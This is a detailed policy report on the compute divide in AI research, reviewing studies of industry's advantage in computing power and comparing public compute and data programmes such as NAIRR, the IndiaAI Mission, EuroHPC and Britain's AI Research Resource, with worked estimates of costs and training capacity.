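Researchers began to measure the compute divide about two years before the release of ChatGPT. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. They treat 2012 as the turning point, because that year a neural network trained on GPUs won ImageNet, a contest to identify objects in photographs, by a margin that surprised most of the field. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, soon took over AI research but affected other areas of computer science much less.

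Ahmed and Wahed estimated how many papers different institutions would have published at ten AI conferences without the breakthrough in deep learning. Using a method called synthetic control, they combined the records of 47 conferences outside AI to closely match those of the AI conferences up to 2012. They used the combined record after 2012 as a forecast and attributed any departure from it to deep learning. Large technology companies published about 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than forecast, and the world's top 50 universities about 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer than forecast, and those ranked 301 to 500 about 6 fewer, though their actual number of papers did not necessarily fall. Companies gained mostly by writing papers with academics, far more often with those at top-50 universities than at the lowest-ranked ones.

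Ahmed and Wahed checked their result by pretending that the breakthrough had happened in 2009 and by applying their method to software engineering conferences, and found no effect in either case. But the method measures the effect of deep learning's arrival, which made data and expertise more valuable as well as compute. Companies had large private datasets, and they hired professors away with salaries that few universities could match. Ahmed and Wahed claim only that compute was part of the explanation, which they support by comparing the vocabulary of the papers.

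*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines which of 650 notable models were in the top quarter for training compute in their own period, and who built them. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of 23 models with more than a billion weights that appeared in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. At NeurIPS 2021, a leading conference, teams with industry authors reported using hardware about five times as powerful as other teams'.

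They feared that this would reduce outside scrutiny, because academics can criticise a company's methods without risking their jobs and are readier to share their work. They tested whether academics share more by examining 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models. Purely academic teams released their code about 81% of the time, compared with an estimated 49% for purely industrial teams. With so few papers, the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

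Later evidence supports the main trend. Epoch AI identified no notable model from academia in 2024, and Llama's popularity fits Besiroglu and colleagues' prediction that universities would turn to models trained by companies. The evidence on hardware is less consistent. Chen and colleagues still find more powerful machines in papers with industry authors, but Hao and colleagues find no significant difference between academic and industrial papers on foundation models. The gap in published research may have narrowed, or papers may report too little to show it. The machines a company uses for its conference papers are also a poor guide to the ones it uses for its products.

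It is hard to establish how much computing power academics can obtain. Allen and Taufer, writing in November 2026, still rely on an April 2024 survey, for which Khandelwal and colleagues recruited 50 respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. Researchers design projects to fit the chips they have, so the fact that most papers use about four GPUs doesn't mean that four are enough.

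### Does more compute produce better research?

Hao and colleagues found that papers from institutions with more GPUs received somewhat more citations. The link was stronger for total computing speed, which also accounts for the speed of each chip. They acknowledge that reputation, professional networks and other institutional resources probably contribute to the link. They also report a link between GPU access and acceptance at all eight conferences, but only ICLR publishes its rejected papers, so accepted and rejected papers can be compared only there. Accepted ICLR papers used more GPUs on average and had larger teams, but the distributions for accepted and rejected papers were very similar.

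Chen and colleagues compared each paper with others on the same topic from the same year, adjusting for conference, team size and number of institutions. Tenfold greater computing speed was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher. Adding hardware to their equation explained only another 0.4% of the variation in citation rank. The 20% of papers with the most powerful machines had 84% to 90% of the reported computing speed but only 27% to 32% of the citations.

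The result looks larger when Chen and colleagues model the number of citations instead of the rank. In that model, ten times the computing speed was associated with 61% more citations. The few papers with very many citations carry much more weight in this calculation, so the advantage may be greatest among them.

These figures don't show what would happen if a typical laboratory had more chips. Strong groups attract good students, grants and industrial partners, all of which bring in both compute and citations. According to Allen and Taufer, a university with specialist staff to help write proposals wins more grants, which pay for equipment and partnerships that help it win further grants. Success can also come before the hardware, as when a company lends its machines to a group whose paper was well received. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the authors' earlier citations and their institutions'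 visibility, the link shrank by about an eighth, but they could not adjust for ability or the quality of the original idea.

Other problems could hide a real benefit. A list of a laboratory's chips is a poor measure of the computing it did, and random measurement errors make a link look weaker than it is. Comparing papers within a topic also misses any benefit from compute that lets researchers move into a more important topic. Finally, the data omit papers that were never written. If a group abandons a pre-training study for lack of GPUs and publishes a good fine-tuning study instead, its citations may not fall at all, but the pre-training question remains unanswered. *The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem* (2026), a position paper, raises concern about this loss and proposes separate benchmark tracks for researchers with little compute.

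In scientific computing, too, it is hard to separate the effect of computing power from that of wealth. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) describes Clemson University research that compared institutions with and without a supercomputer on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest. It covered 212 institutions and measured the papers and doctorates each produced, given its number of faculty and its new graduate students' test scores. Institutions with a supercomputer did better, especially in chemistry, but a university that can afford such a machine can usually afford better laboratories too.

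A more convincing study would compare applicants who narrowly won time on a public machine with those who narrowly missed it. If reviewers scored every proposal and the programme stopped at a fixed score, applicants just above and just below that score would be nearly alike except in the compute they received. Boudou and McKeon (2024) pursue the same aim in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, using the allocation process of XSEDE, an American network of research supercomputers, to separate the effect of limited computing from other differences between scientists. They study scientific research in general. Searches found no equivalent study of AI research, so nobody can yet say with confidence how much additional good AI research a given amount of public compute would produce.

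A programme that shares out GPUs could run such a study fairly cheaply by keeping its reviewers' scores and following the applicants it turned down. It would also have to check whether those applicants found chips elsewhere, because if many did, the comparison would understate the benefit of the compute. Since citations alone would be a poor measure of success, the study should also record which experiments each group proposed and which it managed to run.

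## The case for public computing and data, and how programmes share them out

Governments pay for shared computing without a good estimate of how much research each extra GPU-hour produces, and supporters justify the spending on other grounds. AI hardware costs too much for most users to buy, and companies have little reason to fund research that everyone can use for free. A country that rents its computing power from a few foreign suppliers has to accept their terms. If only AI companies can run large models, nobody else can check the companies' claims about them. Each argument depends on local conditions and favours a somewhat different kind of programme.

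### What the arguments assume

Sharing a large machine costs laboratories less than each buying their own. A hundred laboratories that each need 64 GPUs for three days a year could share one set and keep it busy for 300 days. Commercial clouds already work this way, so high fixed costs justify public money only if researchers also can't pay the commercial rate or the government can get a better one by buying in bulk. Many researchers can't pay, and 85% of the academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed had no cloud budget. But a cash grant to spend with any supplier would solve that problem too, so a national machine also has to be cheaper than the cloud.

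Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, doubts that compute needs a subsidy. Sahdev argues that chip makers and cloud companies will keep cutting the price of a given amount of computing whether or not India pays them, so public money mostly gets India cheaper computing a few years sooner. Those years may be worth paying for, since the largest training runs grow fivefold a year. A long-run fall in price also doesn't guarantee supply. According to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), Indian AI companies had funding in October but were struggling to secure chips, memory and power. When hardware is that scarce, a subsidy may only help some buyers outbid others, unless it persuades suppliers to install more.

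The case for giving researchers public compute relies on the economic idea of a *public good*, which anyone can use without leaving less for others and which its maker can't stop people from using. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) applies this idea to universities and to non-profits such as the one behind Wikipedia. They create knowledge but can't charge everyone who benefits, so they need outside money, and their work increasingly needs AI chips. Only one user can have a given GPU-hour, so compute is not a public good. The argument therefore supports subsidised compute only for people who publish what they find, couldn't have got the chips elsewhere, and lack chips more than they lack staff or data. It suits university programmes better than programmes for start-ups, which intend to sell their products. Governments that subsidise start-ups usually want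 a domestic industry, and they have to show that private investors would not have funded the same firms.

Public compute reduces dependence on foreign suppliers only if it gives users an alternative that those suppliers can't reprice or take away. A voucher for a commercial cloud doesn't do this, as Davies and Vipra point out, because the money goes to the companies the government is worried about. A state-owned machine can free a country from the cloud companies, since no outsider can raise its hourly price once it is running. But the country still depends on chip makers, because the machine usually contains Nvidia chips and its users write programs with CUDA, Nvidia's own software. Davies and Vipra think that most countries have almost no chance of making such chips themselves in the near future.

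Public computing helps outsiders scrutinise AI only where they lack chips, so it does little to help them study a closed model's inner workings. Researchers must also be free to publish unfavourable findings about whoever supplies their computing. OpenAI and Anthropic both provide model access to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the best-known American programme, so a researcher there may be testing a company's product at that company's expense. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can keep their proposals hidden from the private partners, according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides for applicants. Applicants who need the donated models don't have that option.

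### Getting hold of the machines

A government that has decided to pay can get computing power in four main ways, and many programmes mix them.

| Method | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a machine | Control over who uses it; low cost per hour if it stays busy | Slow to buy; a poor choice of chip lasts for the machine's whole life |
| Renting capacity in bulk | Quick start; the supplier bears the risk that the chips go out of date | No capacity left when the contract ends |
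| Giving users vouchers or subsidies | Users choose the chips that suit them; the state needs few technical staff | Money goes to established suppliers; little control over how they run the service |
| Accepting donations | Low public cost; access to the newest commercial products | The donor decides what to give and when to stop |

Governments buy the wrong machines when they misjudge what users will need. Britain built ARCHER2, its national research supercomputer, entirely from CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in ordinary computers. Davies and Vipra report that some people now consider this a mistake because CPUs are badly suited to AI research. They also found that governments often took more than five years to procure traditional research machines. If chip performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, a chip bought at the end of five years will do about seven times as much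 work per dollar as one chosen at the start. But if a government specifies a machine purely for AI, fewer companies can supply it and the government has less bargaining power.

Donations can supplement a small budget. The NAIRR pilot combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in private contributions. The cloud company Voltage Park promised a million hours on H100 chips (*5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, Voltage Park, 2025). That is equivalent to running 114 chips for a year and would cost $2 million at $2 an hour. Donors can also withdraw. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a set of slides from September 2025, lists the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", and all three were still paused in January 2026.

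Computing capacity can be spread across many sites. Chinese cities have opened more than 30 AI computing centres, and a national network is meant to let researchers pay for computing much as they pay for electricity, according to Nagar and Eaves. This extends capacity beyond the capital, but engineers find it hard to make different kinds of chips work together over long distances. Davies and Vipra think it is still unclear whether many small sites can replace a large national investment.

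### From an application to a finished job

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024. Applicants must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, though most don't have to be citizens. They submit a proposal of up to three pages for a project that involves AI. Reviews take place about once a month. At least two reviewers assess each proposal for its fit with the programme's priorities, its technical feasibility and the team's experience. They also consider whether the team is ready to start, whether it needs NAIRR's resources and whether its estimate of computing time is reasonable.

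A committee with a representative of every supplier then matches the successful projects to machines, and may grant less computing time than they requested. If a good proposal needs more than its chosen machine can spare, staff move it to others that can meet as much of the need as possible, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Applicants hear within three months, and successful ones wait another one to three weeks for access. They then have 12 months to use their allocation and must make the results public. A researcher may therefore wait almost four months to start, whereas one who pays for a commercial cloud by credit card can often start the same day.

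Reviewers check the arithmetic in a request. Michael and Middelkoop praise one whose applicants had already timed a training run at 500 hours on an A100 and found an H100 twice as fast. The applicants plan 200 runs of 250 hours each, or 50,000 GPU-hours, plus some time on another type of chip. The typical project in Hao and colleagues' survey, with four GPUs running for 123 days, would use about 11,800 GPU-hours. Purdue University, where the applicants want to run part of their work, has 80 H100s in the programme, and the 50,000 hours would occupy all of them for 26 days.

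A weaker request is for 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants cite earlier experiments that took only 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours, but they don't explain the difference. Other applicants request tokens instead of chips. One, a public data service with a million monthly visitors, asks for $16,000 to use OpenAI's GPT-4o for a year. The presenters call this request excellent, although the monthly cost comes to $1,375, not the $1,335 shown.

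Applicants who do not show that they have worked at a similar scale risk rejection. That protects scarce machines from waste but favours people who have had access before. Davies and Vipra warn that public compute can keep serving a small group who already know how to use it. NAIRR has tried to fix this with a start-up allocation, which lets newcomers use one machine for up to three months. Staff review the short application within two weeks, and the applicant can use the allocation to measure what a full project would need. ACCESS, another NSF programme, covers all fields of research and examines large requests more closely than small ones.

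Programmes that charge nothing have to choose among applicants, because more people want free computing power than can have it. Charging a reduced price discourages wasteful requests and can shorten the queue, but it shuts out people with no budget. A programme can also charge companies and let students in free, but it then has to decide who belongs in each group.

Computing time is of little use to people who can't get the software to run. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said most researchers and start-ups need small groups of GPUs at short notice, and help using them. Public bodies often have to meet security and data-protection rules too. Technical support takes money that could have bought chips, and programmes don't always provide enough support. NAIRR expects course teachers to be their students' main source of technical help.

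### India's subsidised rental

The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, has Rs 103.7 billion (about $1.25 billion at the time) to spend over five years. Sahdev cites an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, a think tank, according to which more than 40% goes on compute subsidies. The government approves private companies that offer GPUs at agreed rates, and pays part of the bill when an approved researcher, start-up or public body books them through a national portal. It doesn't own most of the chips itself.

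Jain counted over 38,000 GPUs and 1,050 TPUs in the pool in December 2025. Users pay under Rs 100 per GPU-hour, compared with more than Rs 200 elsewhere. A start-up that books eight GPUs for 30 days uses 5,760 GPU-hours, which would cost less than Rs 576,000 through the pool and more than Rs 1.15 million elsewhere. At the rate Sahdev gives, about Rs 65 an hour, it would pay about Rs 374,000. If the GPUs are H100s, the booking is almost enough for a two-run experiment with the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model.

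The number of chips in the pool is a poor guide to how much subsidised computing it provides. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had granted 9.318 million GPU-hours to 237 projects by August 2026. That averages about 39,000 hours a project, but 38,000 chips could supply the total in about ten days. The count may leave out separate allocations to companies building large national models. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the suppliers are likely to offer capacity to foreign companies too. Foreign customers help keep the chips in use and make it worth buying more, but Indian researchers may have to compete with them for the same machines.

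Companies building national models get a different deal, in which the state is also an investor. At the end of 2025 the mission was covering up to 25% of compute costs for eight start-ups, with 40% of that support given as a grant and 60% in return for equity. On a bill of Rs 100 million, the state would contribute at most Rs 10 million as a grant and Rs 15 million for shares. By August 2026 the government had selected 20 model proposals, including eight for small language models.

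The government was set to receive a stake of 1% to 2% in one of the companies, Sarvam, in return, through instruments that convert into shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the $1.5 billion valuation in Sarvam's funding round, that would be worth $15 million to $30 million. Davies and Vipra found that few public compute programmes ask for equity. Taking equity gives taxpayers a share of any success, but it also gives the government a financial interest in companies that it regulates and whose rivals apply to it for chips.

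India's mission is also building its own secure cluster of 3,000 GPUs for strategic uses, where renting from a company that also serves foreign customers might be unacceptable. Some states run their own schemes. In September 2026, Gujarat opened a shared GPU service to government departments, institutions and selected start-ups, according to IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026).

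### American coordination and regional hubs

NAIRR was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming permanent, according to Kelley (2026) in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. On 1 September the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced a five-year, $35 million award to set up and run an operations centre with its counterpart in Texas. The centre's tasks include running a single national portal, training users and coordinating suppliers, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*. The award can't be spent on infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The centre can therefore make existing machines easier to find and use, but it depends on other budgets and on donors for more chips.

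Nagar and Eaves estimated in August 2025 that NAIRR offered the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, which they considered too few for the country's researchers. Dahan and colleagues' slides list 1,360 H100s and similar chips at five university centres, along with many older chips. Even 5,000 H100s would be only about 0.3% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

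NSF added a $100 million regional programme in August 2026. Its announcement describes partnerships among state and local governments, universities, industry and philanthropists to expand access to computing and train people to use it. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the programme will begin with ten hubs. An even split would give each hub $10 million. At the cost per chip of the Chinese data centre that Epoch AI studied, that would pay for about 125 H100s and the building to house them, though some of the money will go to staff and partners may add more. A hub of that size could bring in colleges that have never applied to a national programme and could handle most academic projects, but it couldn't train a large model.

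Some states are trying to go further. New York has set up Empire AI, through which its leading universities share computers. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, provides for CalCompute, a public cluster for researchers and start-ups. The law sets up a group to plan the cluster. Before it was signed, Nagar and Eaves noted that the bill left the details for later.

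### Publicly owned machines in Europe and Britain

The European Union relies more on machines that governments buy. Its supercomputing body, EuroHPC, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, half from the EU and half from member states. It reserves half of the computing time for researchers across the EU, and the states that host or help pay for the machines control the rest. Academics can use the machines for free, as can companies that publish their results. Pooling lets small countries share a computer that none could afford alone, but it requires many governments to agree on what to buy and where to put it.

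EuroHPC's *AI factories*, which began in late 2024, combine supercomputers with technical help and aim to serve start-ups and industry as well as academics. Nagar and Eaves describe a plan for 15 factories by 2026 and nine new supercomputers, which would triple EuroHPC's capacity for AI. By October 2025, EuroHPC had selected 19 factories. The public-good argument weakens as companies with products to sell make up more of the users, and a publication rule that suits a university may drive such companies away.

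The EU also plans much larger sites called *gigafactories*. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that there would be seven, at a cost of about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Each would cost about €4.3 billion, enough for roughly 60,000 H100s based on the costs of the same Chinese data centre. A gigafactory could therefore just about match Grok 4's training run, which needs at least 53,000 H100s for nine months, but only by giving one developer nearly the whole site. The EU will have to choose between supporting a few very large projects and thousands of small ones, whereas most public programmes are too small to support very large projects at all.

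Britain's AI Research Resource has its main machine, Isambard-AI, in Bristol and a smaller one, Dawn, in Cambridge. Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, more than NAIRR's whole capacity by Nagar and Eaves's estimate. Its designers made it for training and running AI models, rather than for the simulations that older research computers run.

Britain has funded public computing less steadily than the EU, which has a seven-year budget. In 2024 the government paused a planned supercomputer that would have cost about £900 million over five to six years, then in June 2025 it promised up to £750 million for one in Edinburgh. People Davies and Vipra interviewed before that reversal complained that Britain had to make a new case for each national machine. A long-term budget lets universities hire specialists and plan around the next machine, but it can commit a government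 to hardware that users no longer want. Davies and Vipra recommend committing to long-term goals and funding while leaving the choice of equipment open.

### Pooling capacity among poorer countries

Many countries can't afford even a modest national programme. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, the Indian official Saurabh Garg presented MAITRI, a proposed platform through which countries could share compute, data and models. He had chaired the working group behind it with Kenya and Egypt. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) records the discussion. Joining would be voluntary and create no binding duties, so governments could sign up easily but would have no right to use another country's chips.

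The amounts involved may be quite small. Shikoh Gitau, a technology entrepreneur, told the summit that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to about 5% of that. The need equals about 285 chips running all year, and the supply about 14. At $2 an hour, meeting the full need would cost $5 million a year. Gitau expects the need to reach 7.5 million hours within three years. The current estimate is low, probably because few teams are ready to run large jobs, and better access could create more demand. Gitau's team also scores countries on electricity, skilled staff and institutions. Nigeria ranks first for demand but has trouble with power supply.

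Distance limits some kinds of sharing. Shaun Seow, who runs a network of Asian philanthropists, pointed out that signals between India and Indonesia take 50 to 100 milliseconds. The delay could spoil a live voice service but hardly matters to a training run that lasts a week. Laws that require data to stay in the country are a more serious obstacle because they can rule out training abroad. Seow suggested that countries could instead combine their orders and negotiate a lower price with cloud companies. Another speaker, Martin Tisné, worried that data centres would stand largely unused for lack of suitable data, models or skilled people, and buying jointly would also reduce that risk.

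### Sharing data without running out of it

Data needs different rules from chips because many people can use copies of the same dataset at once. Programmes need public money mainly to collect and clean the data, and their hardest task is getting permission from the people and organisations that hold it.

AIKosh, India's national collection, had 5,722 datasets and 251 models from 54 organisations in December 2025. Contributors control who uses their data, which encourages cautious organisations to take part, but a researcher may find the right dataset in the catalogue and not get permission to use it. The totals are also a poor measure of usefulness, since a dataset can be a short table or thousands of hours of recorded speech. A separate Indian programme, Bhashini, hosts more than 350 models for tasks such as translation and speech recognition in at least 17 Indian languages.

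The state of Telangana is building an exchange for data from government, universities and industry, and aims to have 2,000 datasets ready for AI use between 2025 and 2030. The exchange is *federated*, meaning that the raw data can stay with its owners. In one common way of training a model on federated data, several hospitals might first list their records in a shared catalogue. A researcher then sends the same model to each hospital, which trains it on its own patients' records. The hospitals send back only the changes to the model's weights. A central computer averages the changes, sends out the improved model and repeats the process until the model stops improving.

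The method can make data usable that privacy law or commercial caution would otherwise keep out of reach. Tisné called the lack of progress on privacy-preserving data sharing "a complete tragedy". But the method requires more of the data's owners, who need their own computers and staff and have to store their records in matching formats. The changes to the weights can also reveal something about individual records unless engineers add further protection. Jain warns that a badly designed exchange could shut out smaller institutions, and recommends starting with simple measures such as directories and common standards.

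The United States is spending a comparable sum on shared data and regional computing. In July 2026 NSF announced $83 million in awards for data systems that serve researchers across the country, and the NAIRR operations centre will connect its users to those systems.

Sahdev would shift India's budget much further towards data. Chips are out of date within a few years, but a good collection of speech in a neglected language can serve many generations of models. Companies have little reason to pay for such a collection if few of the language's speakers can afford their products. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* also recommends public support for data in local languages. The case for subsidising this data is stronger than for chips, because the market is less likely to supply it without help. But foreign companies can use open data too, and they have far more computing power to train on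 it. A government that mainly wants better AI for its citizens can accept that. One that wants to build its own AI industry may prefer to restrict access, but then fewer people will benefit from the data.

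## What public computing programmes have produced and what they cost

Public computing programmes mostly report their results as counts of the people and projects they support. Antypas (2025), who directs NSF's computing infrastructure office, reported in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* that the NAIRR pilot had received more than 600 requests and had 350 approved projects under way by April 2025, 15 months after it opened. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students for the first two years, while Nvidia, which lent the pilot some of its machines, counts over 700 projects. Allen and Taufer put the total at about 900 after two and a half years, including teachers.

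Public and private contributions to the pilot totalled $110 million, or about $157,000 for each of 700 projects. The full cost was higher because the pilot relied heavily on machines the government had already bought for other research.

### Demand, supply and effect

Fewer than 60% of requests had succeeded by April 2025, though reviewers were probably still considering some of the others. Researchers were using about 80% of the resources that companies and other partners had contributed, so some went unused even though requests outnumbered awards. A spare software licence, for example, can't replace the H100s a team needs to train a model. Antypas concluded that some users needed faster, more interactive access, and that the largest projects might require several groups to apply together.

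The pilot's computing power was small from the start. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the first AI projects had received a total of 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on each machine's peak speed multiplied by the hours granted on it. Real programs never reach peak speed, and at 40% utilisation the total falls to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Apertus, the Swiss public model, took about five times that lower figure.

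CSET also calculated that the pilot's original machines had the capacity of about 5,000 H100s, the same figure that Nagar and Eaves gave a year later. But 87.5% of this capacity came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to shut down in October 2024. The other machines equalled only about 600 H100s. The 1,360 H100-class chips that university centres have since made available replace less than a third of Summit's capacity.

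The effect of the computing depends on what each team would have done without it, and a project's size gives some indication. Researchers at the University of Michigan built MIST, a family of models that predict the properties of molecules, using a cluster of 40 Nvidia GPUs and another 200,000 GPU-hours on Polaris, a government supercomputer. A laboratory with the usual four GPUs would need almost six years to supply the Polaris hours alone, so MIST could hardly exist in its present form without a large grant from some source. Cornell researchers, by contrast, used a small start-up allocation to test how well AI systems tie and untie simulated knots, and a university that wealthy might have found the chips itself.

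A few projects report effects on people's work. Boston University is using Nvidia's machines to train a language model that helps analysts write reports on disease outbreaks. The director of the university's computing institute told Nvidia that a report that used to take experts several hours now takes about two minutes. This estimate comes from the project's own side, and health officials would still have to show that faster reports help them contain outbreaks.

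Economists and computing staff have tried to put a money value on XSEDE, a national network that cost more than $20 million a year until ACCESS replaced it in 2022. *Use of accounting concepts to study research* prices XSEDE's services at what commercial suppliers would charge for them. This method can show whether the government could have bought the same help for less, but not whether the research was any good, because a service can be worth its market price and still contribute to research of little value. The 4,542 publications that cite ACCESS, by its own count of June 2026, are also limited evidence of the programme's value, since some of the researchers could have used other machines.

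### Who gets the computing time

Most of the computing goes to universities that already do a lot of research. White, DeLeon and colleagues (2024) found in *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* that people at the most research-intensive American universities made up 70.8% of XSEDE and ACCESS users between 2014 and 2023 and consumed 77.3% of the computing. Allen and Taufer's study of research spending covers 146 such universities, equal to about 7% of the number of institutions that ACCESS has served. The larger universities that award master's degrees but few doctorates accounted for about 5% of users and less than 2% of the computing.

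Computing time is even more concentrated among individuals. During the first 16 months of ACCESS, a tenth of users consumed about 90% of it. When each project leader's users are counted together, the top tenth of leaders account for a little under 80%.

These figures cover every field of science, and GPU jobs were still a small part of the total in 2023, so the pattern for AI research could differ. An equal split between institutions would be a poor target, because research-intensive universities employ more people who need a supercomputer and a small teaching college might leave most of its share unused. But demand depends partly on past access, and several features of the application process favour people who already have access.

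Large awards account for most of the computing, and under ACCESS a board reviews the largest requests only twice a year. NAIRR requires experience at a similar scale, which favours groups with their own clusters because they can run the necessary tests before applying. Other groups must first get a start-up allocation and then apply again.

Applicants also need to know how to write the request. Michael and Middelkoop list common reasons requests fail, including writing in the style of a grant proposal and putting references in the wrong document. An experienced colleague can explain this in an afternoon, but a researcher without one may learn it from a rejection and lose several months.

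Some universities employ people to give this advice. In 2021 more than 700 Campus Champions at over 300 American institutions were helping local researchers use national machines, according to *Strategies for Democratization of Supercomputing* (2021). ACCESS has served about seven times as many institutions, so many of its users probably have no champion nearby. In their guide, *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, research computing staff at the University of California, Riverside, advise newcomers to try a start-up project before submitting a full proposal. Allen and Taufer add that academics with heavy teaching loads have less time to apply.

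Making applications easier had not clearly brought in new groups by the end of 2023. Over the previous decade, the number of people running jobs on the national machines rose steadily, but the number of project leaders whose groups ran jobs stayed flat. Most of the growth came from graduate students, which suggests that existing groups got bigger. ACCESS now reports twice as many projects and leaders as XSEDE had. The increase may have come after 2023, or ACCESS may be counting leaders who hold an allocation but haven't used it.

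Web services have reached many more people than direct access has, while using little computing. A *science gateway* is a website that runs a particular program on a supercomputer, so that a biologist can submit a protein sequence and get a predicted structure without applying for time or learning to use the machine. White and colleagues found that 35,185 people ran jobs through gateways in those 16 months, compared with 11,524 who ran them directly. (The first figure counts some people twice and misses others.) Gateway users accounted for only 3% of the computing. A programme meant to help as many people as possible could therefore run open-weight models behind a website and keep most of its chips for the few groups that need to train a model.

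### What one grant can train

Nvidia gave some NAIRR projects at least four of its DGX machines for at least a month. Each machine holds eight GPUs, which makes 32 in total. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the team achieves 40% of that, a 30-day month (2.59 million seconds) provides:

32 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.3 × 10²² FLOP

A common rule of thumb for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of compute is to use 20 training tokens for each parameter. For a model with N parameters, the number of tokens D is then 20N, and the formula for training compute, 6ND, becomes 120N². Setting this equal to the grant's 3.3 × 10²² FLOP gives an N of about 16.6 billion, so the grant could train a model of that size on about 330 billion tokens. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 3,000 times as much compute as the grant provides, and Grok 4's training run used about 15,000 times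 as much.

The speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second is right for an H100, but Nvidia's account of the programme doesn't specify the chip. Nvidia's datasheet for DGX Cloud, the service through which it lent the machines, lists eight A100s, an older chip, in each machine. The University at Albany's *DGX Cloud* page describes a system with 32 H100s, so Nvidia has supplied both chips, and their speeds differ enough to matter.

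| | 32 H100s for a month | 32 A100s for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at 40% utilisation | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 1.0 × 10²² FLOP |
| Model size at 20 tokens per parameter | 16.6 billion | 9.3 billion |
| Size of a 10²⁶ FLOP run by comparison | 3,000 times larger | 9,700 times larger |

Most developers today would train a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model costs less to run. In the month, the H100s could train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 690 billion tokens. The smaller version of Apertus, which is the same size, was trained on 15 trillion. The calculation also assumes that the first attempt works, but a careful team would use much of its month on trial runs.

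The grant is still generous for most academic purposes. It provides 23,040 GPU-hours, about twice the typical project's total in Hao and colleagues' survey. The two-run experiment with the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model would use about a quarter of those hours on H100s.

Nvidia valued its contribution at about $30 million, and the first part of it was 1,000 machine-months, according to FedTech (2024). That would be enough for 250 grants of the minimum size, and equals 5.76 million GPU-hours, slightly less than Apertus needed for a single training run. If the machines account for the whole $30 million, Nvidia valued each GPU-hour at about $5.20, including software and technical support. At $2 an hour, the same chips would cost $11.5 million. Donors' valuations can therefore overstate how much computing power a programme provides.

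Even donated machines required public money for staff. NSF paid the San Diego Supercomputer Center to set up the machines for each group, monitor their performance and work out how best to run projects on them, as Bruch (2024) reports in *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*.

### Apertus, a public model at commercial scale

Switzerland has trained a much larger model, Apertus, by giving one project a big share of a national supercomputer, Alps. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed the model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which runs Alps. The main part of Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100-class GPU with a CPU. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) describe the work in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*. The final training run lasted about three months and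 used up to 4,096 chips at once. On average it used about 2,750, or about a quarter of the chips in the main part of Alps.

The technical report *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by the run's 6 million GPU-hours gives about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, just under a third of an H100's peak. That is respectable for a machine that also serves climate scientists and weather forecasters. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost $12 million.

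The same hours would have supplied about 500 typical-sized academic projects. NAIRR's reviewers would probably never approve such a request, since it would take all 1,360 of the pilot's H100-class chips for six months. A country that wants its own large model has to decide in advance to put one project ahead of hundreds of others.

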